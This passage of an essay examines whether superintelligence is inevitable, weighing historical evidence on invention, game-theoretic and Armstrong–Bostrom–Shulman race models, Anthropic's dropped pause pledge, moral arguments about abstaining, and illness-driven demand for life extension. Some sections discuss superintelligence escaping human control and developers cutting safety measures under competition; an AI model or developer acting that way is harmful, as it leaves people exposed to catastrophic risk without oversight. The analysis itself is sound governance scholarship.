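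Under the second premise, inventions also come soon after they become possible. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, used Claude to estimate the earliest feasible date for a wide range of inventions. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most arrived fairly promptly. Powered flight needed a light but powerful engine, which existed from about 1880, and the Wright brothers flew only some fifteen years after the earliest feasible date. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late. In a passage that *(Roughly) Daily* quotes, Potter writes that it seems common, or at least might be, for a technology to appear decades after it becomes possible.

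Crawford (2022) proposes that an invention must be technically possible and have a market. People can remove the market, for example by banning sales or refusing to buy. Anaesthesia shows that an invention can be late even when both conditions seem to be met, since patients presumably wanted painless surgery long before they got it.

Potter's sample also necessarily leaves out anything that nobody invented. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the inventions in such a sample arrived within a century of becoming possible. If people have passed over an equal number of possible inventions, the true share is 40%. Nobody knows how many they have passed over, because inventions that were never made leave no dates or patents. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* warns of a related mistake, which is to look back at the coincidences that led to a discovery and conclude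 that it must have been "in the air". As an essay on Verfassungsblog points out, deliberate refusals are also easy to miss, which can make people too pessimistic about restraint.

Barnett and colleagues give a more recent example of a technology arriving soon after it became possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years later, in 2022. Drago points to earlier choices that he thinks brought general AI decades closer. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind such models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. His claim is hard to check, but the two-year gap is not evidence against it, because it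 covers only the last step in the development of GPT-4.

### Societies that developed apart

The main evidence for the third premise comes from Mexico. Barnett and colleagues write that when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, the number zero, dyed cotton, currency and monumental stone buildings. Both also had monarchs, nobles, tax officials and professional armies.

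The list is striking, but its compilers chose the items after seeing which ones matched. A list of differences would include ocean-going ships, steel and guns. Without a rule for counting similarities and differences, nobody can say whether the two societies were mostly alike. Spain also did not develop everything on the list by itself. It got zero, for example, from India by way of the Arab world, so the comparison is between Mesoamerica and a large part of Eurasia.

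Barnett and colleagues also say that widely separated civilisations independently developed the wheel. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. A determinist can reasonably answer, as Big Think summarises, that the region had no animals strong enough to pull carts and that the terrain was often unsuitable. Drago objects that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. But in Eurasia wheelbarrows seem to have come thousands of years after carts, so their absence in Mexico may not need a special explanation.

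The wheel therefore does not refute the claim that societies converge when their circumstances are similar, but it does show how easily that claim can become untestable. If determinists may explain each divergence by some difference in circumstances found afterwards, no divergence can count against the claim.

Determinists also often dismiss differences between premodern societies on the grounds that those societies were not properly technological. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, goes through possible tests for a "real" technological civilisation, such as monuments, lasting art, good treatment of its people and resilience, and finds each circular or arbitrary. If only societies with monuments and standing armies count as civilisations, then all civilisations have them by definition. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and powerful society without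 a writing system. The surviving evidence is also a biased sample. In the second century, the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning burned them down and left almost nothing.

The determinist's best reply comes from the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes. He argues that under capitalism an "economic force field" guides the use of new techniques, so technical change followed a more regular path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that premodern societies also innovated and that historians still disagree about which technologies made the Industrial Revolution possible. Even if Heilbroner is right, this regularity depends on capitalism, which people made and could change, however hard that would be.

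Convergence among premodern societies may not support determinism. Drawing on the historian Patricia Crone, the economist Brad DeLong notes that most Eurasian civilisations settled into similar agrarian empires, which lasted for centuries without industrialising. Industry began in one corner of Europe and spread from there. We therefore have only one independent case of a society reaching computers, and nobody can tell from it whether the others would have done so. A determinist can rightly reply that one was enough, since everybody else could copy it, but copying is different from separate societies converging.

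The twentieth century offers better tests, because industrial countries lost contact with each other. Clancy reports that during the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' papers grew further apart in subject each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans largely neglected. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he took it to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done much work on such problems. Both blocs still built hydrogen bombs, satellites and computers, though spying and earlier shared knowledge helped. This fits Clancy's picture of a secure trunk and uncertain branches.

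### Accident, steering and coordination

Some critics of Mechanize reply that history depends on a few people at decisive moments. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, which may have prevented a nuclear war. The critics argue that many such accidents add up, so possible histories diverge. A determinist can accept the story but deny that it generalises. A nuclear war would have stopped research, which is one of Chalmers's defeaters, but a smaller accident may only delay an invention, since people can try again the next year. Accidents can therefore make the date of an invention very uncertain while its eventual arrival remains likely. They can also change an invention's effects. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had far less effect there, partly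 because they needed thousands of characters.

Drago argues instead that people have steered technology on purpose. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on price. The American government paid for the Moon landings when there was no commercial demand for them, and so created an early market for integrated circuits. These are good counterexamples to a fixed order. They are weaker evidence that people can refuse a technology permanently, because in both cases government money made something arrive sooner. Barnett and colleagues can accept all of this, since they want to hasten automation. Drago also mocks them for recruiting engineers to a cause they call inevitable, but it is consistent to expect an event and try to bring it forward.

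Drago's complaint that their claim shifts is more damaging. They begin with technologies in general but later say only that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", which lets them set aside human cloning and nuclear power. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to disprove, because any technology that people refused can be dismissed as not advantageous enough. The determinist can avoid this by saying in advance what counts as overwhelming, for example a doubling of economic growth within a decade. AI might well meet such a test, but few earlier technologies would, so most of the history of invention would no longer count as evidence.

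Another objection is that humanity may become better at acting deliberately. Today it is a poorly coordinated collection of states and companies, but a civilisation with better ways of reaching and enforcing agreements could choose its path through the tech tree. Past failures to steer technology would then be a poor guide to the future. The determinist can reply that this is only a hope, and that the coordination has to arrive before the technology it is supposed to control. AI currently advances noticeably within months, while treaties usually take years. But the outcome would then depend on whether the coordination or the technology came first, which the tech tree does not determine.

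### Arrival, date and form

The evidence supports the claim that somebody will probably develop a technology if it is possible, many people can see its value and enough of them remain free to pursue it. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, likewise suspects that major technological paradigms tend to appear eventually, one way or another. But he is asking about societies where technological improvement is already the rule, so we can learn little from his answer about a society that has decided against a particular improvement.

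The date is much less fixed. Prerequisites rule out very early dates, but some useful inventions came long after they became possible, and governments have brought others forward by paying for them. Barnett and colleagues themselves allow that delay may be possible. A thirty-year delay could decide whether someone who is now forty lives to see the singularity, even if it doesn't affect whether the singularity happens.

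The argument is weakest on the form that technologies take. Clancy thinks policy can greatly influence the order in which technologies arrive and their details, and Vinge's four routes to greater-than-human intelligence do not all have the same prerequisites. Mechanize argues that full automation will replace tools that merely assist people because it will be more profitable, but the history of aluminium and the telephone has no bearing on which is more profitable.

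## The argument that someone else will build it

The claim that another team will always build what one team refuses to build depends on competition. In 1993 Vinge argued that the economic, military or even artistic advantage of adopting each advance in automation is so compelling that a ban only affects who gets the technology first. This pressure works even if nobody wants a superintelligence. A bank may want faster trading and an army better targeting, and each purchase pays for the next advance.

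The argument that someone else will build it is a strong one against a ban in one country. Vinge makes a bolder claim, that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the result. The argument is harder to apply to that claim, because it is unclear who "someone else" would be. It could be a small group working in secret. A more serious possibility is a government that signs a ban and then cheats because it suspects the others of cheating.

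Vinge's picture of superintelligence also undermines part of the argument. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. But a machine that is nobody's tool gives its builder no advantage over a rival. The earlier steps towards superintelligence do give an advantage, while people are still in control. The last step is attractive only to someone who can control the result, or who wrongly believes they can. Vinge also thought competition would make control harder, because rules strict enough to keep a machine safe would make it less able, and competitors would therefore prefer the more dangerous versions.

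### What competition can force

Dafoe's 2015 theory extends the point from automation to technology in general. A society can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that military and economic competition "forces us through", answering the old objection to determinism that technology merely opens a door.

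This pressure can work without any actual war or bankruptcy. Governments imagine what a rival could do to them and adapt beforehand, just as aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels so that they don't have to learn from crashes. Dafoe concedes that this makes the theory hard to test, because a critic can always attribute a government's decision to an ideology of military greatness.

His clearest case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers brought everyone who could make firearms to one place and paid them not to make any, until the country had lost the skill. The policy lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commander Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to open Japan to trade, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and then Japan set out to learn every industrial technique the West had.

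Japan's refusal failed because other countries had not refused. If every country had given up guns and steam engines, Perry could not have forced Japan to open. The theory assumes that at least one group adopts the technology and can reach the rest, so it explains why refusal by one society fails, but not why refusal by every society would fail. Distance also matters, and Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppes could not have waited so long.

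Dafoe also tries to explain why scholars disagree about determinism. Those who study individual engineers and decisions find choice and accident everywhere, while those who compare civilisations over centuries find regular patterns. He compares this to studying water, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples, the Moon explains the tides, and neither explanation refutes the other. Determinism therefore fits large scales better than small ones. The arrival of superintelligence within the next few centuries might be like a tide, but what a handful of companies and governments do in the next ten years is more like a ripple. This fits one reason Dafoe gave for joining DeepMind, which was that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people.

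He grants that military competition has declined. He also accepts that environmental selection can eliminate a society that beats all its rivals but cannot sustain its way of life. A technology that destroyed its owners would be a bad adaptation in the same way, but if it destroyed everyone else too, no society would be left for selection to favor.

### A race between two

A simple game shows how much depends on that last possibility. Suppose that two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 1. But if anyone races, there is also a probability p of a disaster that leaves both countries with −20 instead. The figures are invented. Your average result is then:

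| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | −20p |
| You race | 5 − 25p | 1 − 21p |

If the other country races, you do better by racing too for any p below 100%, because your rival is already risking the disaster and holding back would not protect you. If the other country holds back, racing is better only when 5 − 25p is greater than 3, or p is below 8%.

When p is below 8%, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each choose sensibly both end up worse off. With p at 5%, each side gets about zero if both race and 3 if neither does. In this case, Vinge is right that wanting to avoid the race is not enough.

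Once p is above 8%, neither country gains by breaking mutual restraint, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Each country's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other. It does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is greater than (1 − p)/(24p − 1).

| Probability of disaster | Confidence you need that the other will hold back |
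|---|---|
| 8% | 100% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 15% | 33% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 30% | 11% |

The more both sides fear the disaster, the less trust they need in order to hold back. In this game, governments in deadly fear of it would hold back even if they strongly suspected each other of cheating, which is the opposite of what Vinge claimed. He would be right only if they had almost no trust in each other.

If one country is more optimistic than the other, its optimism can lead both to race. Suppose that one country puts p at 5% and the other puts it at 20%, and that each knows the other's estimate. The optimistic country races. The pessimistic one now expects −4 from holding back and −3.2 from racing, so it races too, even though it expects a loss either way. Evidence about the size of the risk is therefore more useful when the most confident competitor also believes it.

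Verification can deter cheating even when fear of disaster does not. If a country can detect that its rival is racing early enough to catch up, the cheat's payoff is 1 − 21p instead of 5 − 25p. With no risk of disaster, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of early detection exceeds 50%. If p is 5%, a 20% chance is enough. The threat to join the race is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But detection is useless if it comes after the lead has become decisive, and an intelligence explosion might leave little time.

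The game also assumes that two racers create the same risk as one. If competition raises the risk enough, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that races, because joining in adds more danger than it is worth. If one racer creates a 10% risk, this happens when two create a risk of more than about 14%.

### How many teams, and what they know

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this kind of race, in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where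 e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the importance of skill compared with risk-taking. Winning instead of losing is worth se, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises, and increases with μ.

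The formulas for all three states of knowledge give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that the widest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

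Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its nearest rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the circumstances, since full knowledge can be safer when skill and enmity both matter little.

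More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, at μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

This can be reconciled with the case for verification, which also gives competitors information about each other. A country can learn whether its rival is keeping an agreement without learning how good the rival's engineers are. Information about compliance supports restraint, while information about capability can intensify a race already under way. In practice, inspectors may find it hard to provide one without the other. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

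The number of competitors will probably grow. Dafoe observes that the methods behind today's AI became practical only when computing was cheap, and that once it is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment. More people then have to hold back. If you are 95% confident that each rival will hold back, independently of the others, you can be 77% confident that all of them will when there are five. With ten rivals, your confidence falls to 60%, which is below the 64% needed in the two-player game at a 10% risk.

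*Racing to the Precipice* represents safety as a single number. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe specific cuts that developers in a race might make. Developers may do less safety research, refuse to delay a system to install and test controls, and avoid any control method that slows the system down or uses much computing power. Most of these cuts would be hard for outsiders to see.

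The race model cannot show that superintelligence is inevitable, because it assumes that somebody builds it. In the model, no team can stay out of the race, and nobody gets anything from a world without AI. The model does support the claim that competitors who cannot avoid a race can make it less dangerous by merging, becoming less hostile to each other, or choosing technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

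### A pledge to pause

Anthropic recently gave competition as its reason for weakening a promise to pause AI development. In September 2023, it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which covered the training of more powerful models and described the pause as temporary.

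Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The company kept other obligations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, provides for published risk reports with external review and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

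In the two-player game, the old pledge meant holding back whatever the other side did, which is a poor strategy against a rival that races. The change is therefore what we would expect if the competition argument is right. But a company under commercial pressure also has an interest in saying that it had no choice, so its explanation is not independent evidence of how strong the pressure was. The company also cited the lack of regulation as a cause, which implies that it might have kept a rule that bound its rivals too. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

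A board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A pledge to pause was useful for the same reason, since competition was always going to be fiercest when a pause was most needed. Unlike Odysseus, however, a developer that pauses has to worry about who will build the technology instead.

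Abandoning a pledge can also change what others expect. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments from AI companies worthless. If the risk of disaster is 10%, a fall in confidence from 70% to 60% is enough to make a country or company race when it would otherwise have held back. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later in 2026, so the pressure did not prevent every delay.

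### Whether abstaining changes nothing

People also use the argument to justify taking part. An engineer may think it would be better if nobody built superintelligence and still accept a job building it, because the company would otherwise hire someone just as good. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), through the example of a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons.

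In Glover's best-known case, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, although the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answers that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if that share is too small for anyone to perceive. This answer works against a programmer who says that her part in a huge project is negligible, but less well against one who says that someone else would do her work if she refused. If another bandit would have taken the same beans, the villagers would have been just as hungry had one bandit stayed at home.

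Derek Parfit, who took up Glover's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Suppose ten companies cause a disaster that any nine of them would have caused. Each can truthfully say that its withdrawal would have changed nothing. Without something like Parfit's principle, we would have to conclude that none of them did wrong, which is hard to believe.

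Bernard Williams had already objected to judging such choices by their outcomes alone. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but can get a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more harm. Williams thought George would still be right to refuse, because each person has a special responsibility for their own actions. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would reply that George is putting his own moral purity ahead of the weapons' victims.

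Parfit and Williams both accept for the sake of argument that refusing changes nothing, but in practice it usually changes something. In the earlier example of ten teams with a 10% chance of success each year, one team's withdrawal lowers the yearly chance that somebody succeeds from 65% to 61%, which delays the event by about five weeks on average. That is short compared with a lifetime, but the delay would affect everyone alive, for better or worse.

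Withdrawal can also make the technology safer. Armstrong and colleagues discuss merging teams rather than quitting, but their formula covers both. Under full enmity and with no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 60% with five teams and 50% with four. At half that enmity, going from five teams to four reduces it from 20% to zero. The team that leaves is then slightly better off than if it had stayed, with an expected value of 0.50 instead of 0.48, because it gains more from the safer race than it loses by giving up its chance of winning. The result depends on the remaining teams noticing that they have one fewer competitor and taking fewer risks.

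The same model raises a problem for a company that joins the race in order to be the careful one. The company may well reduce the risk if it replaces a reckless team, but if it is an additional team, it may lead the others to cut corners. "Someone else would have done it" justifies joining only if the company takes someone else's place. The model cannot settle whether an unusually careful company does more good than harm, because it assumes that all teams respond to incentives in the same way.

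A company's example can also influence regulation. GovAI points out that voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. No other company had to follow Anthropic's example in 2023, but its rules gave legislators something to copy.

Dafoe's warning still applies here. He thinks that people who want to influence history should put their effort where it can have lasting effects, not where the rest of the system will cancel it out. That is a good reason to prefer refusals that others can see and join. An engineer who quietly turns down a job and is replaced the next day has probably achieved little.

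### Predictions that help to bring themselves about

Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suspect that something similar is happening with AGI. Anyone who believes that AGI must come, and that the first to build it will gain an enormous advantage, has a strong reason to race for it. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

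Fisher and Severini trace the argument back to Vinge, who called the singularity inevitable when he first wrote about it in 1983 but appealed to competition only in 1993. They suggest adding a "competition explosion" to Chalmers's explosions in intelligence and speed. They also distinguish strong "transformationalists" such as Vinge and Kurzweil, who consider a transformation by AI certain, from weak ones such as Bostrom, who consider it likely. The strong version requires certainty that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that history will keep following the same pattern and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini regard this as closer to faith than to science.

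Estimates that look independent may share the same origin. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. But Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys, and that only 31% of those approached in the more recent survey replied. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer. Company leaders then repeat the conclusion with more confidence than the surveys can support. In 2021, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a coming technological future as "unstoppable".

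The belief can also spread outside the industry. Dotson (2015) studies how citizens come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and links this to the Silicon Valley slogan of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not have to ask anyone first. Citizens who think they have no say are less likely to demand one, and governments have less reason to negotiate restraint when citizens aren't demanding it.

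Fisher and Severini do not measure how much of the investment in AI depends on a belief in inevitability, and some of it surely doesn't. A company may buy computing power simply because its customers pay for the results. In the two-player game, if both countries put the risk of disaster below 8% and cannot verify restraint, they race whatever they expect of each other. A prediction that they will race is then correct, but not self-fulfilling, because they would race even if they didn't believe it.

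When the risk is 20%, both countries race if each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other will hold back, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. If each thinks the chance is 50%, both hold back and are also proved right. The technology, the payoffs and the danger are the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the race might easily conclude that it had been unavoidable.

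With more competitors, a small change in expectations can have large effects. Suppose one of ten companies races regardless, a second will race if it sees one other doing so, a third if it sees two, and so on. All ten end up racing. If the second company waited until two others had started, only the first would race. This would not be a successful refusal, because the first company might still build superintelligence, but that company would have no close competitor and regulators would have only one company to deal with.

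Alarm about AI can also encourage restraint. In May 2023 many AI researchers signed a statement comparing the risk from AI with other causes of extinction. Fisher and Severini recount that less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited such warnings when he proposed steps towards international governance of AI. They complain that he mistook a divided profession for a united one. In the terms of the game, a warning about danger raises p, which makes restraint easier, whereas a claim of inevitability makes each side less confident that the other will hold back. A government that wants its rivals to stop therefore has a reason not to say that stopping is impossible, even if it privately expects a race.

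## Illness, the wish to live longer, and consent to risky technology

Competition explains why companies and governments keep developing the technology, but the demand for medical treatment could drive the same development even without rivals. Nearly everyone who falls ill wants treatment, though few people want a singularity. A man with Parkinson's disease accepts an electrode in his brain because it stops the tremor. Later patients accept a better implant, then a drug designed by an AI system, then a procedure that repairs the damage of ageing. Each patient makes a sensible decision, but only about the treatment on offer. On this argument, the treatments add up to a technology that the same people would have rejected if it had been described to them all at once.

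For this argument to work, illness must make people much more willing to take risks, and patients must be able to change rules that stand in their way. Their separate decisions must also amount to consent to their combined result, which is the hardest part to defend.

### Bridges to a longer life

Kurzweil hopes to extend life in three stages, which he calls bridges. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), which he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, the first bridge is diet, supplements and existing medicine. These should keep readers alive until the second, biotechnology that slows disease and ageing. The third is microscopic robots that repair the body from inside. People can start on the first bridge without wanting the third, as long as they want to be alive in fifteen years.

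Kurzweil's 2001 essay on accelerating returns describes a similar path for the brain. Surgeons were already implanting devices to control tremors and restore hearing. He expects these implants to be replaced by robots small enough to swallow, and thinks the same robots could expand a healthy person's memory a trillionfold. A patient who accepts the robots to treat a tremor has therefore already accepted the device that Kurzweil's predicted merger with machines depends on.

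Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Kurzweil said in 2024 that diligent people would reach it by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the critical chapter on him. He answered "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years.

An American aged 65 could expect about 14 more years of life in 1950 and just under 20 in 2019, a gain of about one month a year. Kurzweil's forecast of escape velocity requires a gain of twelve months a year. People would still die even after medicine reached escape velocity. If medicine held a person's yearly risk of dying at 1%, roughly that of an American aged sixty, the chance of surviving another 500 years would be about 0.7%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, it would be 61%. In 2009 Kurzweil wrongly claimed that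 by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty.

Kurzweil's interest in the subject is personal. His father died of a heart attack at 57, when Kurzweil was 22, and Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's belongings in the hope that an AI will one day use them to recreate him.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a similar hope and has suffered a similar loss. His 2024 essay, also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes what could go right with advanced AI. He predicts, as quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results Amodei imagines, including preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also thinks the human lifespan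 might double to about 150 years, which could give people now alive enough time to reach escape velocity.

Amodei's father died of a rare illness in 2006. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Amodei said that the illness had killed about half of its patients, but that within a few years a new treatment could cure about 95% of cases. He was angry with critics who call him a "doomer", because he knows how much harm a delay can do.

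Kurzweil expects people to adopt useful treatments, and superintelligence to grow out of the same series of small advances. Amodei expects companies to build powerful AI first, and the AI then to find cures. Amodei's order gives patients a more direct reason to want the AI itself, but they would have to support it before any doctor could prescribe those cures. By contrast, gradual adoption is hard to refuse because each treatment already works.

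### Joy and Kurzweil

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepts that "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" can produce great power and great danger. He had asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots. Hillis, who had said he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200, replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which he found reassuring. Joy did not, and he wanted people to refuse before the small advances added up.

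Joy was most afraid of things that copy themselves, such as engineered organisms, microscopic robots and intelligent machines. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, they can spread. Small groups might be able to make them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His best precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He admitted that inspectors would find commercial technologies much harder to monitor. He thought nobody should pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction.

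In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asked whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. He also argued that medicine cannot advance without chemistry, physics, computing and a rich economy, quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on this point. Kaczynski had concluded that people should give up modern technology altogether. Kurzweil rejected that conclusion but agreed that the benefits and dangers were deeply entangled. He wrote that broad bans would drive research underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

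Ray Kurzweil told Congress in 2003 that the suffering still in the world made continued research a moral imperative (*Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*). *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) adds the objection that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress on every front. He also wants regulators to weigh the risks of a new medicine against the known harm of delaying it.

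The question about cancer patients is powerful, but Joy had not proposed cancelling all bioengineered treatments. He thought rice with added vitamin A was probably good, and he remembered that better treatments had greatly helped his diabetic grandfather. Kurzweil conceded that they disagreed mainly about how finely to separate acceptable research from dangerous research. Still, Joy never said exactly which research should stop, so patients had some reason to worry about what he would restrict.

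The charge of tyranny also counts against Kurzweil's own programme, which seems more intrusive than inspecting laboratories. He proposes random, confidential blood tests for new germs. Once people have software running in their bodies and brains, he expects governments to have a legitimate need to monitor it on occasion. He admits that the potential for abuse is obvious.

Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. But Joy had already pointed out in his essay that a computer virus can at worst disable machines and networks. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat. They probably would, but the first outbreak could kill many people before the response worked.

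### How illness changes the bargain

Patients accept worse odds than healthy people, sometimes far worse. Slevin and colleagues (1990), in the *British Medical Journal*, asked roughly 100 people with newly diagnosed solid tumours to imagine an intensive course of chemotherapy with severe side effects, and to give the smallest chance of a cure that would make it worthwhile. The median answer was 1% among the patients, 10% among specialists in cancer drugs and 50% among matched people without cancer. For a 1% chance of a cure, 53% of the patients would have accepted the treatment, compared with 19% of the matched group.

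The study compared different people at one time and did not follow healthy people into illness. Patients about to start chemotherapy also have a reason to persuade themselves that it is worth having. But self-persuasion alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap between 1% and 50%, and the gap supports the premise that people cannot easily predict what they will accept when they are ill.

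Patients are more selective when treatment offers extra time instead of a cure. Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998) interviewed 81 people with advanced lung cancer who had already had chemotherapy. Only 22% would have chosen chemotherapy over supportive care for three more months of life, while 68% would have chosen it if it substantially eased their symptoms without lengthening life. Some would have accepted severe side effects for one extra week, and others would have refused them even for two extra years.

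Many patients also misunderstand what they are accepting. Weeks and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,193 Americans who had received chemotherapy for lung or bowel cancer that had spread. The treatment could prolong their lives but was very unlikely to cure them. Yet 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with bowel cancer did not report understanding that a cure was so unlikely. Some patients who seem willing to accept long odds have therefore misunderstood them, and their consent is weak support for any argument that relies on it.

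### Who wants to reach 120

Survey answers about much longer lives depend heavily on the question. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 2,012 American adults, 56% said they would not want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, while 38% said they would. About two-thirds thought that most other people would want them. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. Yet 63% said that medical advances that prolong life are generally good. Many people therefore approve of these advances but do not want the much longer lives they could lead to, as the argument from illness assumes.

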